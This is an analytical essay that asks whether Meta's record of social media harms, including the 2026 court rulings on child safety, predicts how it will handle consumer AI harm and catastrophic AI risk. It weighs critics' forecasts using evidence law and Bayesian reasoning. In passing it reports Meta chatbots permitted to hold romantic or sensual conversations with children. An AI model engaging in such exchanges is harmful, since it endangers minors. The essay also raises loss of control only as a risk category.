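# Does Meta's social media harms record predict how it will manage frontier AI risks?

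## What is Meta's record, and what is it supposed to predict?

Meta Platforms is the American technology company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded it as Facebook in 2004, renamed it in 2021 and still runs it. Since 2023 it has also released AI models meant to compete with those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Critics argue that because Meta handled the harms of its social networks badly, it will handle the dangers of advanced AI badly too.

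The evidence for that argument is Meta's platform record, meaning the documented harms of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and how the company responded to them. Four episodes make up most of that record.

### The platform record

In the Cambridge Analytica affair of the mid-2010s, an outside developer's personality quiz app collected data on the Facebook users who installed it and on their friends, which Facebook's technical rules then allowed. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and used the data to profile and target voters. As many as 87 million users were affected, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026). Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015 but told those users only in 2018, after newspapers had exposed it. The Federal Trade Commission, the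 US consumer-protection regulator, imposed a $5 billion penalty in 2019, and in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered a further $25 billion, which Meta plans to appeal.

The harm in Myanmar was physical. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Officers and nationalist monks had used Facebook for years to spread hatred of them. Investigators for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. Later that year Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and conceded that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. The investigators were not a court, but Facebook did not dispute their central point.

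In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and the US securities regulator. She had worked on integrity, Meta's name for detecting and reducing abuse and harmful content on its platforms. In a slide from 2019, Meta's researchers wrote that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most other issues in the survey more girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. The slide's finding and Meta's reply can both be true. Because the survey recorded what teenagers believed about themselves, it is weak evidence about causes. It is rather good evidence of what Meta's researchers were telling its managers.

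Child safety is now the best-documented part of the record, because New Mexico took Meta to trial over it. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) includes several of the company's own measurements. In June 2019, an internal document on inappropriate contact with children on Instagram reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that People You May Know, the feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. These figures show what people inside the company had measured and when, but give little indication of how much damage followed.

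### What the courts decided in 2026

For decades, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, kept most cases like these from reaching juries because it protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The 2026 plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over Meta's own product design and its statements about the safety of its products.

The first decision came in Santa Fe on 24 March. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023 under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The state had asked for about $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends*.

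The $375 million verdict against Meta is mainly a penalty for misleading people about risk. According to the court, the evidence concerned whether Meta's statements and omissions accurately disclosed the risks of its platforms. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away had they known. Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* reported the verdict more broadly, as a finding that Meta harms children's mental health.

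A juror named Archuleta told the Albuquerque Journal that two of the twelve jurors dissented and that the jury struggled to agree on what counts as "grossly unfair." She thought Meta had proved that it does care about children, but she also thought the verdict had done justice. She put the number of violations at 37,500, which the jury estimated to be a quarter of the state's teenagers. The court's figure is 75,000, which would fit two violations for each of those teenagers.

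A day later a Los Angeles jury decided a different kind of claim, that infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications made Instagram and YouTube defective products. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as KGM, testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, two years below Instagram's minimum age, and later developed depression and body dysmorphia. Jurors saw an internal Meta document that read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." They found both Meta and Google negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with 70% of the total, or $4.2 million, assigned to Meta, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

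The sum is trivial for Meta, but the case matters more because it was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide about 2,000 similar lawsuits. It also concerned one person's history, and the defence pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which leaves room for other causes. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in early June to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and that Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July.

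The New Mexico case then went into a second phase, without a jury. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard three weeks of evidence in May on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. On 6 August he ruled that they were, because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that damage teenagers' health and safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports that he compared Meta to a factory whose pollution drifts beyond its fence. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

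Biedscheid also put Meta under a five-year decree that includes monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications, tighter controls on contact between adults and minors, and closer review of reports of child sexual abuse. He did not order the changes the state most wanted, which were to Meta's algorithm and to infinite scroll and autoplay. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the winning side, records that he rejected Section 230 as a defense against liability. Yet he cited the same law, along with the First Amendment, as a reason he could not order those changes. Meta has said it will appeal both the August order and the March verdict. Torrez expects the appeal over the August order to take "months, if not years".

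On 26 August, eight days into a federal trial in California, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, by far the largest payment of the summer. The other terms include a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18, an independent auditor, and an injunction against further misleading statements about safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The states' allegations included that Meta illegally collected data from children under 13. Meta denies the allegations, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), and the case settled without any finding on them. In October Meta settled with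 the plaintiffs in another Los Angeles test case before it could reach a jury. Sources close to the company said it had done so for business reasons, according to AFP's *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). A settlement is weak evidence of guilt or innocence, since a company facing enormous potential liability may pay to end a case it expects to win.

Causation is still the most contested part of Meta's record. Biedscheid found that problematic social media use is one cause of a youth mental health crisis in New Mexico, and acknowledged evidence from both sides that genes, family, neighbourhood and poverty also shape mental health. Meta says teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". An appeal court or better research could substantially change the conclusion. But causation matters less for predicting how Meta will manage AI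 than it does for damages, because a company can manage a risk badly even if the risk later turns out to be small. The useful evidence is what Meta knew about the risks, what it did about them and what it told the public. A jury has ruled against Meta on what it told the public, subject to appeal.

### Two kinds of AI harm

Meta's record is supposed to predict how it will manage the severe risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Managing these risks means finding, measuring, reducing and disclosing them. Typically, a developer tests a model before release to see whether it could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer decides what result would be too dangerous, adds safeguards or restricts access where necessary, and publishes some account of this process. Meta, like several of its competitors, has published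 a safety framework that sets out its rules.

"AI harm" covers two easily confused things. Consumer AI harm is harm to individual users from AI products, such as a chatbot's sexual conversation with a child. Catastrophic risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm. Meta's framework covers the risk of such harm from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (an AI system acting in ways its developers can no longer stop or correct).

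Harms from Meta's consumer AI are so closely related to its social media record that one court order covers both. The August decree requires Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized exchanges with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with a child, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. The chatbots reach many of the same users through the same apps, and Meta has the same commercial reason to keep those users talking. Evidence of harm also reaches managers in the same form, as complaints, user reports and survey results that they can act on or ignore. How Meta responded to that evidence on Instagram is therefore a fairly direct indication of how it might respond to similar evidence about a chatbot.

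Catastrophic risk has few of these features. Small harms may not precede the first large one, so a developer has to act on test results and argument. Helping a user build a nerve agent earns no advertising revenue, so the incentive to maximize engagement is mostly absent, but the temptation to cut testing short and release early remains. Late correction may also be impossible. Instagram's engineers can switch off a bad feature overnight, but a developer cannot take back open weights (model parameters that anyone can download) once it has released them. Meta's record could still be relevant to catastrophic risk less directly, for instance by showing how candidly the company reports its own test results. It seems quite possible that the record predicts how Meta will handle consumer AI harms but not catastrophic risks, so evidence for the first prediction shouldn't automatically count as evidence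 for the second.

### Who builds Meta's AI

Meta has had an AI research laboratory since 2013, but it joined the present race in February 2023, when it released Llama, a large language model, to researchers. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with open weights and a licence that allowed most commercial use, and Meta released Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025 on broadly similar terms. In June 2025, after Llama 4's disappointing reception, Zuckerberg combined the company's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put Alexandr Wang in charge as chief AI officer. Wang had founded Scale AI, a training-data company in which Meta had just bought a 49% stake. The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and Meta has since released more Muse models.

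Meta's social media and AI work share only some of their leaders, which complicates the inference from one to the other. Zuckerberg has had the final say over Facebook, Instagram, Llama and Muse. Wang arrived years after the internal documents of 2019 and 2020, from a company that had never run a social network. The faults in the platform record should carry over to the AI work if they came from Zuckerberg or from the way the company makes its money. There is much less reason to expect that if they came from the teams that built Instagram's recommendations.

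### Compared with what, and over what period?

"Meta will manage AI badly" is too vague to test, partly because it names no comparison. Every company will fall short of an ideal developer, so Meta's falling short would not show that its record had predicted anything. A comparison with other frontier developers is more informative, but much of the platform record is shared across the social media industry. The Los Angeles jury assigned 30% of the damages to Google, which is itself a leading AI developer, and Snap and TikTok settled with the same plaintiff before trial. Anthropic has never run a social network, so it has no comparable record. A third option is to compare two forecasts about Meta, one made by somebody who knows the platform record and one by somebody who knows only that Meta is a very large, rich, competitive company building AI. If the two forecasts are the same, the record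 adds no predictive information.

The test also needs a fixed period, because courts can rule years after the conduct in question. The rulings date from 2026, but most of the internal documents that the New Mexico court cites date from 2019 to 2022. Counting the rulings as new misconduct alongside Meta's 2026 AI decisions would confuse the evidence with the outcome it is meant to predict. A fair test uses Meta's conduct on its platforms up to early 2023, including what courts have since revealed about it, to predict its AI conduct from the first Llama release to the end of 2026. The test should check, separately for consumer AI harm and catastrophic risk, whether knowing that record leads to better predictions than knowing only what kind of company Meta is.

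## Why do critics think the record will repeat itself in AI?

In 2023, before many people had used a Meta chatbot, critics began using the company's social media record to predict how it would handle AI. Because they made this argument in advance, events could prove it wrong, which is rarely true of comparisons drawn afterwards.

### What the critics said, and when

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Zuckerberg about the first Llama model. Within days of its release to approved researchers, the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The senators wrote that Meta should have foreseen this and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They said Meta's documentation was thin compared with what OpenAI had published about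 GPT-4. They also reported that Llama wrote a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money, while ChatGPT refused.

The two senators barely mentioned Meta's social media record. They argued mostly from what the company had just done with an AI model, which is better evidence about how it will handle AI than anything that happened on Instagram. They also conceded that open access helps outside researchers find and fix weaknesses, and experts told VentureBeat that the senators' letter threatened open-source AI.

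Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts argued from the platform record. On 27 September 2023, Markey (2023) asked Zuckerberg not to release any chatbots until Meta understood their effect on young users. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported three days earlier that Meta planned dozens of chatbot characters to attract those users. Markey cited Messenger Kids, an app for children aged 6 to 12 with a flaw that let them get around its protections against talking to strangers. He also expected chatbots that seemed like real people to keep teenagers on Meta's apps longer, which would bring in more data and advertising. Meta unveiled the chatbots the day Markey made his request, according to MediaPost's *Meta's New Chatbots Could Fuel 'Manipulative' Advertising, Lawmaker Warns*.

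Meta did not pause as Markey had asked. Its policy vice president, Kevin Martin, replied that the company was building in safeguards before launch, expanding access in stages and limiting the features to people aged 13 and over (Meta, 2023). Asked whether Meta had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users, Martin listed parental controls and guides for teenagers but named no such study. Two years later, after Reuters had published internal rules that let the chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, Markey (2025) told Zuckerberg that Meta had proved his warnings right. He now wanted Meta to bar minors altogether and described this as the request he had made in 2023, although his first letter had asked for a temporary pause that covered everyone.

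Jonathan Taplin, a writer and former film producer, extended the argument to regulation in *Move fast and break things?* (The Hill, 2024). He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety. Meta opposed it. Taplin argued that Meta had kept the profits of social media and left the public to bear the harm, and that it was doing the same with open weights, because it can neither recall a released model nor see how people use it.

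The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, made the fullest case. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) traced a pattern from Cambridge Analytica, Myanmar and teenagers on Instagram to Meta's chatbots. They were responding to Meta's plan to let AI assess the risks of new products. They argued that the record could repeat itself quite literally, because an AI trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve the same kinds of product. They gave no evidence that Meta trains the AI that way.

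Meta's safety framework covers catastrophic risk but not harm to children. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue that this is because Meta guards against whatever threatens its profits. If they are right, we should expect Meta to manage catastrophic risk better than consumer AI harm, which weakens part of the critics' case.

*Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) compares Meta with its rivals, which most of these critics did not do. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, and Zuckerberg did not join them. Yank-Jacobs pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had worried publicly about runaway AI in the 2010s, while Zuckerberg spent that decade building products that, in Yank-Jacobs's view, addicted teenagers and fed political extremism. A long history of stated concern is only modest evidence of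 careful conduct, but Yank-Jacobs at least identifies the companies Meta is supposed to be worse than.

### Four causes that critics run together

A past pattern is a good guide to the future if its causes persist. Critics point to four causes of Meta's record, often together. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, for example, move from Zuckerberg's choices to the pursuit of engagement to overruled staff within a single paragraph. Each cause could carry over to AI without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

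The simplest reason is that Mark Zuckerberg still controls Meta. The company's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares on 1 April 2026. That gave him 60.8% of all votes, though he held only about 13.5% of all shares, so he can outvote all other shareholders combined. NorthStar Asset Management, an investor that wants one vote per share, claims that 88% of outside shareholders supported the change in 2025. The proposal came up again in May 2026, when shareholders rejected the outside proposals, Barchart (2026) reports. Meta's board defends the arrangement by saying it lets managers concentrate on the long term.

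Voting control shows that Zuckerberg can decide, but the inference also requires that he make the important AI safety decisions himself. He made at least one, when Meta's leaders could not agree on whether to release Llama 2 openly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Fortune (2024) that Zuckerberg ended the argument with "Okay, we're just going to do it." Zuckerberg had first heard from people on every side, according to Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI at the time. It is harder to show that his judgement also caused the failures on Meta's platforms. His voting control could also serve safety, because it would let him hold back a dangerous model for a year even if every other shareholder objected.

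Haugen attributed Facebook's conduct to its financial incentives. "No one at Facebook is malevolent," she said in October 2021, but the incentives were misaligned because Facebook earned more when people consumed more content (Fortune, 2021). Meta still describes its business model as advertising, and its revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion. In May 2025 Zuckerberg predicted that people would want an AI that understands them "in the way that their feed algorithms do" (Fortune, 2025). The same incentive applies to AI wherever Meta earns more from longer conversations, either by showing advertisements around them or by learning from them what to advertise. In 2023 Martin told Markey that Meta had no specific plans to put advertisements in chatbots' answers but might later use the conversations to personalise advertising. The advertising argument is therefore strong for chatbots but weak for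 catastrophic risk.

Former employees also describe a culture that discounts warnings. Jason Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate in written answers that lawyers stopped some studies because it would be "risky" for the company to have the data. He wrote that after Haugen's disclosures in 2021, lawyers reviewed nearly every research report he published and had the results edited. This is one man's account, and when Meta faced similar allegations about its virtual-reality products, it answered that it had approved 180 studies of young people's safety and well-being, according to Social Media Today.

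If Sattizahn is right, some bad news never gets written down, which is a worse problem than managers ignoring it. The equivalent in AI would be a test for dangerous capabilities that nobody runs, or a result that lawyers soften before executives see it. That would happen only if Meta's AI researchers worked under the same kind of legal review, but many of them came from other companies and publish in a field that expects test results.

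Meta's culture looks less fixed in Haugen's more recent account than in her earlier one. In an interview with El País in May 2026, she said that Meta invested in safety for about two years after her leak, hiring many people and building many systems. She said Meta and the rest of the industry then retreated after Elon Musk dismissed the safety and moderation staff at X, formerly Twitter, and suffered no consequences. On this account, Meta is more careful when carelessness has consequences, so a forecast about its AI would depend a good deal on regulators and rivals.

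The last of the four causes is the habit of launching first. "Move fast and break things" was Facebook's early motto, and "Move Fast" is still the first of the core values Meta lists for its shareholders, where its explanation praises "methodically removing barriers that get in the way". This habit suits most software much better than it suits open weights. But critics still need to show that it is why Meta's AI teams release models, and Zuckerberg offers a different reason. In September 2026 he said he worried much more about a small number of labs controlling very capable AI, and he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to hold back advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Whether he believes this or it merely suits Meta, it leads to early release.

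Other companies also have this habit. Evins (2025), who worked on public policy at both Twitter and Meta, sums up the social media era as "move fast, ask forgiveness, resist oversight" in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution*. He makes the same charge against the whole AI industry.

### Seven predictions

Testing the critics' case requires predictions of conduct that might not happen. Few of the critics wrote explicit forecasts, so the seven below restate their arguments as forecasts. Each includes the date of these critics' earliest clear statement about AI and whether it came before the conduct it concerns.

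1. Meta's AI products will reach minors before the safeguards are ready. Markey stated this in advance in September 2023, though only just, since Meta announced the chatbots that day. Besides Messenger Kids, the platform record offered a complaint in which 33 states alleged that Meta had known for years that millions of children under 13 used its services, as Senator Markey's office (2023) noted that December. Martin wrote that the safeguards came first, so the test is whether they worked for the teenagers who had access.

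2. Managers will override internal warnings when heeding them would cost growth. This is hindsight as a claim about AI. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji made it in September 2025, after news reports that Zuckerberg had largely ignored staff who objected to giving minors romantic chatbots. It's also hard to test fairly, because internal warnings tend to come out when something has gone wrong. If Meta listened to a warning and quietly dropped a feature, outsiders may never hear of it.

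3. Fixes will follow outside exposure. Markey and EPIC both said this in September 2025, after Meta had changed its chatbot rules in response to Reuters, so it is hindsight too. An opinion piece in Salon by a campaigner from the advocacy group UltraViolet describes the platform version: in July 2025 Meta announced new safety features for teenagers days after receiving a petition with 136,000 signatures. Timing like this proves less than it seems to. Meta faces criticism nearly every week, so almost anything it fixes will come soon after some complaint. A proper test would also count the problems Meta fixed before anybody outside had noticed them.

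4. Meta's public claims about safety will be rosier than independent measurements. Blumenthal and Hawley came close to this in June 2023, but their complaint was that Meta had disclosed too little, which is different from painting too bright a picture. The stronger version is a reconstruction from the platform record, particularly from the gap between Haugen's documents and Meta's public assurances. It is probably the most useful of the seven for catastrophic risk, where outsiders depend heavily on what a developer reports about its own tests.

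5. Meta will release models quickly and in ways that are hard to reverse. Blumenthal and Hawley gave this warning after the first Llama had leaked but six weeks before Meta released Llama 2, so for Llama 2 and everything later it counts as advance warning. It was not a difficult forecast, though. The senators themselves noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success, and anyone who took him at his word could have predicted the next release without knowing anything about Instagram.

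6. Meta will resist binding outside rules. Taplin made this argument in 2024, when Meta already opposed SB 1047, so it is advance warning only about later laws. He noted that several other large technology companies opposed the bill as well, which makes opposition a poor way to tell Meta from its rivals. A more specific sign would be a readiness to accept voluntary promises and then read them narrowly. In 2023 Martin welcomed the safety commitments that Meta and other developers had made to the White House, but told Markey that they concerned future frontier models and not the AI features Meta had just released. He did add that Meta had published details of its safety work on Llama 2.

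7. Meta will cut safety teams when its priorities change. This is hindsight. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cited two cuts in 2025, the break-up of Meta's Responsible AI unit in 2023 and the end of its contracts with outside fact-checkers. The first already concerns AI, and the second came too late to serve as a platform precedent for it. An earlier precedent does exist: Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, in which Haugen worked, after the 2020 election and moved the staff to other teams.

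Past events prompted the forecasts about overridden warnings, late fixes and cut teams, so those events can't count as evidence that the forecasts are right. The real test of these three is Meta's conduct after September 2025. The results could also help show which of the four causes is at work. If Meta repeats its old mistakes with chatbots but tests its most capable models carefully and reports the results candidly, advertising is the most likely explanation. If it is careless with both, Zuckerberg or the company's culture becomes a more likely explanation, unless its competitors are just as careless.

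## When is a company's past evidence, and when is it only an attack on its reputation?

A defender of Meta could object to all seven predictions by arguing that a plan for AI safety is good or bad no matter who wrote it, so bringing up Cambridge Analytica only makes people dislike Meta. This objection accuses the critics of an ad hominem argument, which attacks the person making a claim rather than the claim. The accusation is sometimes fair, and we can say fairly precisely when.

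### Attacking the arguer

Douglas Walton's *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) describes two forms of ad hominem argument and treats neither as automatically a mistake. In the direct form, the attacker says that a person has a bad character and concludes that nobody should accept that person's argument. Lawyers do this to witnesses in cross-examination, often rightly, because a jury that didn't see the crime has to rely on the witness's honesty. Walton would ask how good the evidence of bad character is, whether character matters to the question under discussion, and whether the attacker concludes that the claim is false or only that it deserves less weight coming from this person.

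The circumstantial form adds a charge of inconsistency. The attacker shows that someone's actions conflict with what they recommend, and infers that they don't sincerely believe it. In Walton's example, a parent tells her child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child points out that she smokes. The child would be wrong to conclude that her argument is worthless, since she may have good medical evidence. He can reasonably doubt her sincerity, though she can answer that nicotine is addictive and that this is a good reason not to start.

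The inconsistency also has to be real. Walton describes a critic who calls a hunter barbarous for killing animals for sport. The hunter responds by asking why the critic eats beef. The critic doesn't kill animals for amusement, so the fact that he eats beef does little to rebut his criticism.

Dave Lee of Bloomberg made a circumstantial attack on Zuckerberg's argument for giving everyone access to powerful AI. According to The Week's *Meta*, Lee told readers "Don't buy it" because Zuckerberg had changed his position too often, most notably by banning Donald Trump from Facebook and later attending his inauguration. These reversals are some reason to doubt that Zuckerberg will hold the same view of AI in a few years, but they have no bearing on whether wide access to AI is dangerous.

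Most of the seven predictions are claims about Meta, such as "Meta will cut its safety teams," so Meta's past conduct is relevant to them, just as a driver's accidents are relevant to an insurer. They are not ad hominem arguments, because they don't respond to anything Meta has argued. The ad hominem objection applies only when critics use the platform record to dismiss an argument Meta has made, for instance that open weights help outsiders find flaws, since the truth of that claim doesn't depend on who makes it.

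*Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* goes further than Walton by denying that any such fallacy exists. It argues that ad hominem is a kind of argument that is sometimes legitimate and sometimes not. This disagreement matters little for judging Meta, because either way someone has to work out whether the company's past conduct makes the conclusion more likely.

### What courts do with past acts

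American courts face this problem whenever a defendant has done something similar before. Rule 404 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023) bars lawyers from using a person's character, or past acts that reveal it, to prove that the person acted the same way on a particular occasion. A prosecutor trying a man for a killing last month can't use an unrelated killing last year to argue that he is the type who kills.

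The usual reason for banning character evidence is that jurors may misuse it, not that past acts are irrelevant. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable. It doesn't have to prove the whole case, which is the point of a remark quoted in the drafters' notes that "a brick is not a wall." The notes also quote a California commission's view that character evidence has "slight probative value and may be very prejudicial", because it can lead jurors to punish someone for having a bad character, whatever happened on the day in question.

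Wagner (2013) points out in *Criminal Corporate Character* that police may suspect a man of a second crime because they know about his first. Jurors who don't know how he became a suspect may then decide he is guilty because it seems too unlikely that an innocent man would be accused of the same thing twice. This is an example of detection bias, which arises when some people or companies are watched more closely than others. Meta is an obvious candidate for it, because reporters and attorneys general who had spent years investigating Instagram were likely to look hard at Meta's chatbots. A second scandal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Wagner thinks the danger is smaller for companies than for people, because a company can investigate for itself and explain to a jury why it came under suspicion.

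The ban has large exceptions. Under Rule 404(b), a court may admit past acts for another purpose, such as to show motive, plan, knowledge or absence of mistake. If a man says he didn't know the package contained drugs, a prosecutor may be able to show that he has carried such packages before. Capra and Richter write in *Character Assassination* (2018) that lawyers cite Rule 404(b) more often than any other rule of evidence, and that courts use it to admit past misdeeds every day.

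Critics who blame Meta's advertising are arguing from motive, which resembles a use of past conduct that courts allow. HitRecord's *I Co-Starred With Mark Zuckerberg* makes this argument, claiming that Meta wants as much of people's attention as possible and is building its AI "to do the exact same thing as its social media platforms". The author is plainly contemptuous of Zuckerberg, but the argument rests on Meta earning more when people talk to its AI for longer, which anyone can investigate.

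Meta's record is even better evidence of knowledge and absence of mistake. After years of internal research on teenagers, Meta could not plausibly say it didn't know that a product designed to hold their attention might harm some of them. But this matters mostly for deciding how much to blame Meta once a chatbot has done harm, and doesn't show that the harm will happen. Someone could even argue that this knowledge leaves Meta better placed to avoid the mistake next time.

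The critics' broadest argument is that Meta is careless or dishonest and will therefore be careless about biological weapons too. Rule 404 keeps this inference from character from juries, but the inference could still be useful in a forecast, because a forecaster is not deciding whether to convict anybody. Wagner notes that even in criminal cases, US prosecutors consider a company's history of similar conduct when deciding whether to charge it, and the character rules don't apply when federal judges pass sentence.

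It is unclear whether Rule 404's ban on character evidence covers companies. Most courts assume that it does without examining the question. Stannard, in *The Liar and the Loophole*, also finds the rules unclear and wants them amended to include companies, partly so that lawyers can use a company's earlier dishonesty to challenge its testimony. Wagner would rather exempt companies from the ban. He argues that a company's past predicts its conduct better than a person's does, because company decisions involve many people and follow settled policies, so a small change in circumstances is less likely to alter them. Kim, in *Characteristics of Soulless Persons*, likewise attributes a company's character to its "internal operating system", separate from the characters of the people who work there. The rule is also disputed for individuals, and Goode (2024), in *The Case for Abolishing the Civil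 Character-Evidence Rule*, opposes the blanket ban in civil cases.

If Wagner and Kim are right, critics should check whether Meta still makes decisions the same way, such as whether its AI launches go through the same kind of review as Instagram's features did. Wagner adds that a company can demonstrate reform more easily than a person can, because policy changes leave documents behind. Meta could publish those documents to show any reforms it has made.

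### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A jury needs to know whether a witness is honest because it did not see the crime. People outside an AI company are often in the same position. If Meta says it tested a model and found that it would not seriously help someone make a nerve agent, very few outsiders can check.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose sensibly between two experts who disagree. He considers the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them. The arguments are hard to judge when they rest on what he calls esoteric statements, which the layperson cannot check. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available.

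Goldman argues that laypeople can judge an expert's track record even if they can't check the expert's claims when they are made, because some claims become checkable later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust on the next one.

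The New Mexico trial also let anyone compare Meta's public statements about child safety with its internal measurements, which nobody outside the company could do in 2020. The jury concluded that Meta misled people, though Meta plans to appeal. Recommending teenagers' accounts to groomers has almost nothing in common with testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but in either case Meta could tell the public less than its own researchers know.

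How much the record should count depends on what Meta publishes. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer, and Zuckerberg said developers would also get access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, Fortune (2026) reported. A researcher can download Muse Glimmer and test whether it refuses a dangerous request, so Meta's reputation is nearly irrelevant to that question. Open weights, which many critics consider Meta's most reckless habit, therefore also reduce how much anyone has to rely on Meta's word. But they don't show what happened inside the company, such as whether it ran a test and dropped the result, or whether executives overruled the person who ran it.

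Publishing some of the evidence isn't enough, because a company can choose which results to release. *A Point of View*, an essay on trust, warns that untrustworthy people "withhold or fiddle the evidence". If Sattizahn is right that Meta's lawyers stopped some studies of its users, outsiders would still wonder what was missing from any AI tests Meta published. They would need the test methods, the failures and a list of what Meta had planned to test.

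A developer also has an interest in passing its own tests, whatever its history. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-sponsored ones. Companies may have picked better drugs to study, but the gap is large enough to suggest caution about any company's results on its own product. The same caution should apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so Meta's platform record can only justify any extra caution that Meta deserves.

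The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should judge whether somebody is trustworthy before deciding whether to trust them, and that this means assessing their competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters", according to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for the UK's assessment of university research. Meta's platform record helps in judging its honesty and whether it keeps its promises, but helps very little in judging whether its scientists know how to test a model for biological risks.

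### How much should the record change a forecast?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a record like Meta's should change a reasonable person's estimate that a company will manage AI risk badly. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of large AI developers manage risk badly, and that 80% of those have a bad platform record, compared with 40% of developers that manage risk acceptably.

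Out of 100 such developers, 30 manage AI risk badly, and 24 of those have a bad record. Of the other 70, 28 also have a bad record. So 24 of the 52 developers with a bad record, or about 46%, manage AI risk badly. Learning that a developer has a bad record therefore raises the probability that it manages AI risk badly from 30% to about 46%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 80 divided by 40, or 2. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 2 gives 60 to 70, which is again about 46%. If the platform record bears only weakly on catastrophic risk, the ratio might be 1.2, which gives odds of 36 to 70 and raises the probability only to about 34%.

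A critic could reasonably call a 46% chance of bad management alarming, but it is still slightly less likely than not, and many critics write as if the matter were settled. Raising the probability from 30% to 90% would require a likelihood ratio of 21. If 80% of bad managers have such a record, fewer than 4% of acceptable ones could have it, which seems hard to believe of companies that run enormous social networks.

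If close scrutiny gives even acceptable managers a 60% chance of a bad record, this detection bias lowers the ratio to 1.33, and the probability reaches only 36%. The argument about Meta therefore depends more on how often a better-run company in its position would have a similar record than on how bad Meta's record is.

### Where the 30% comes from

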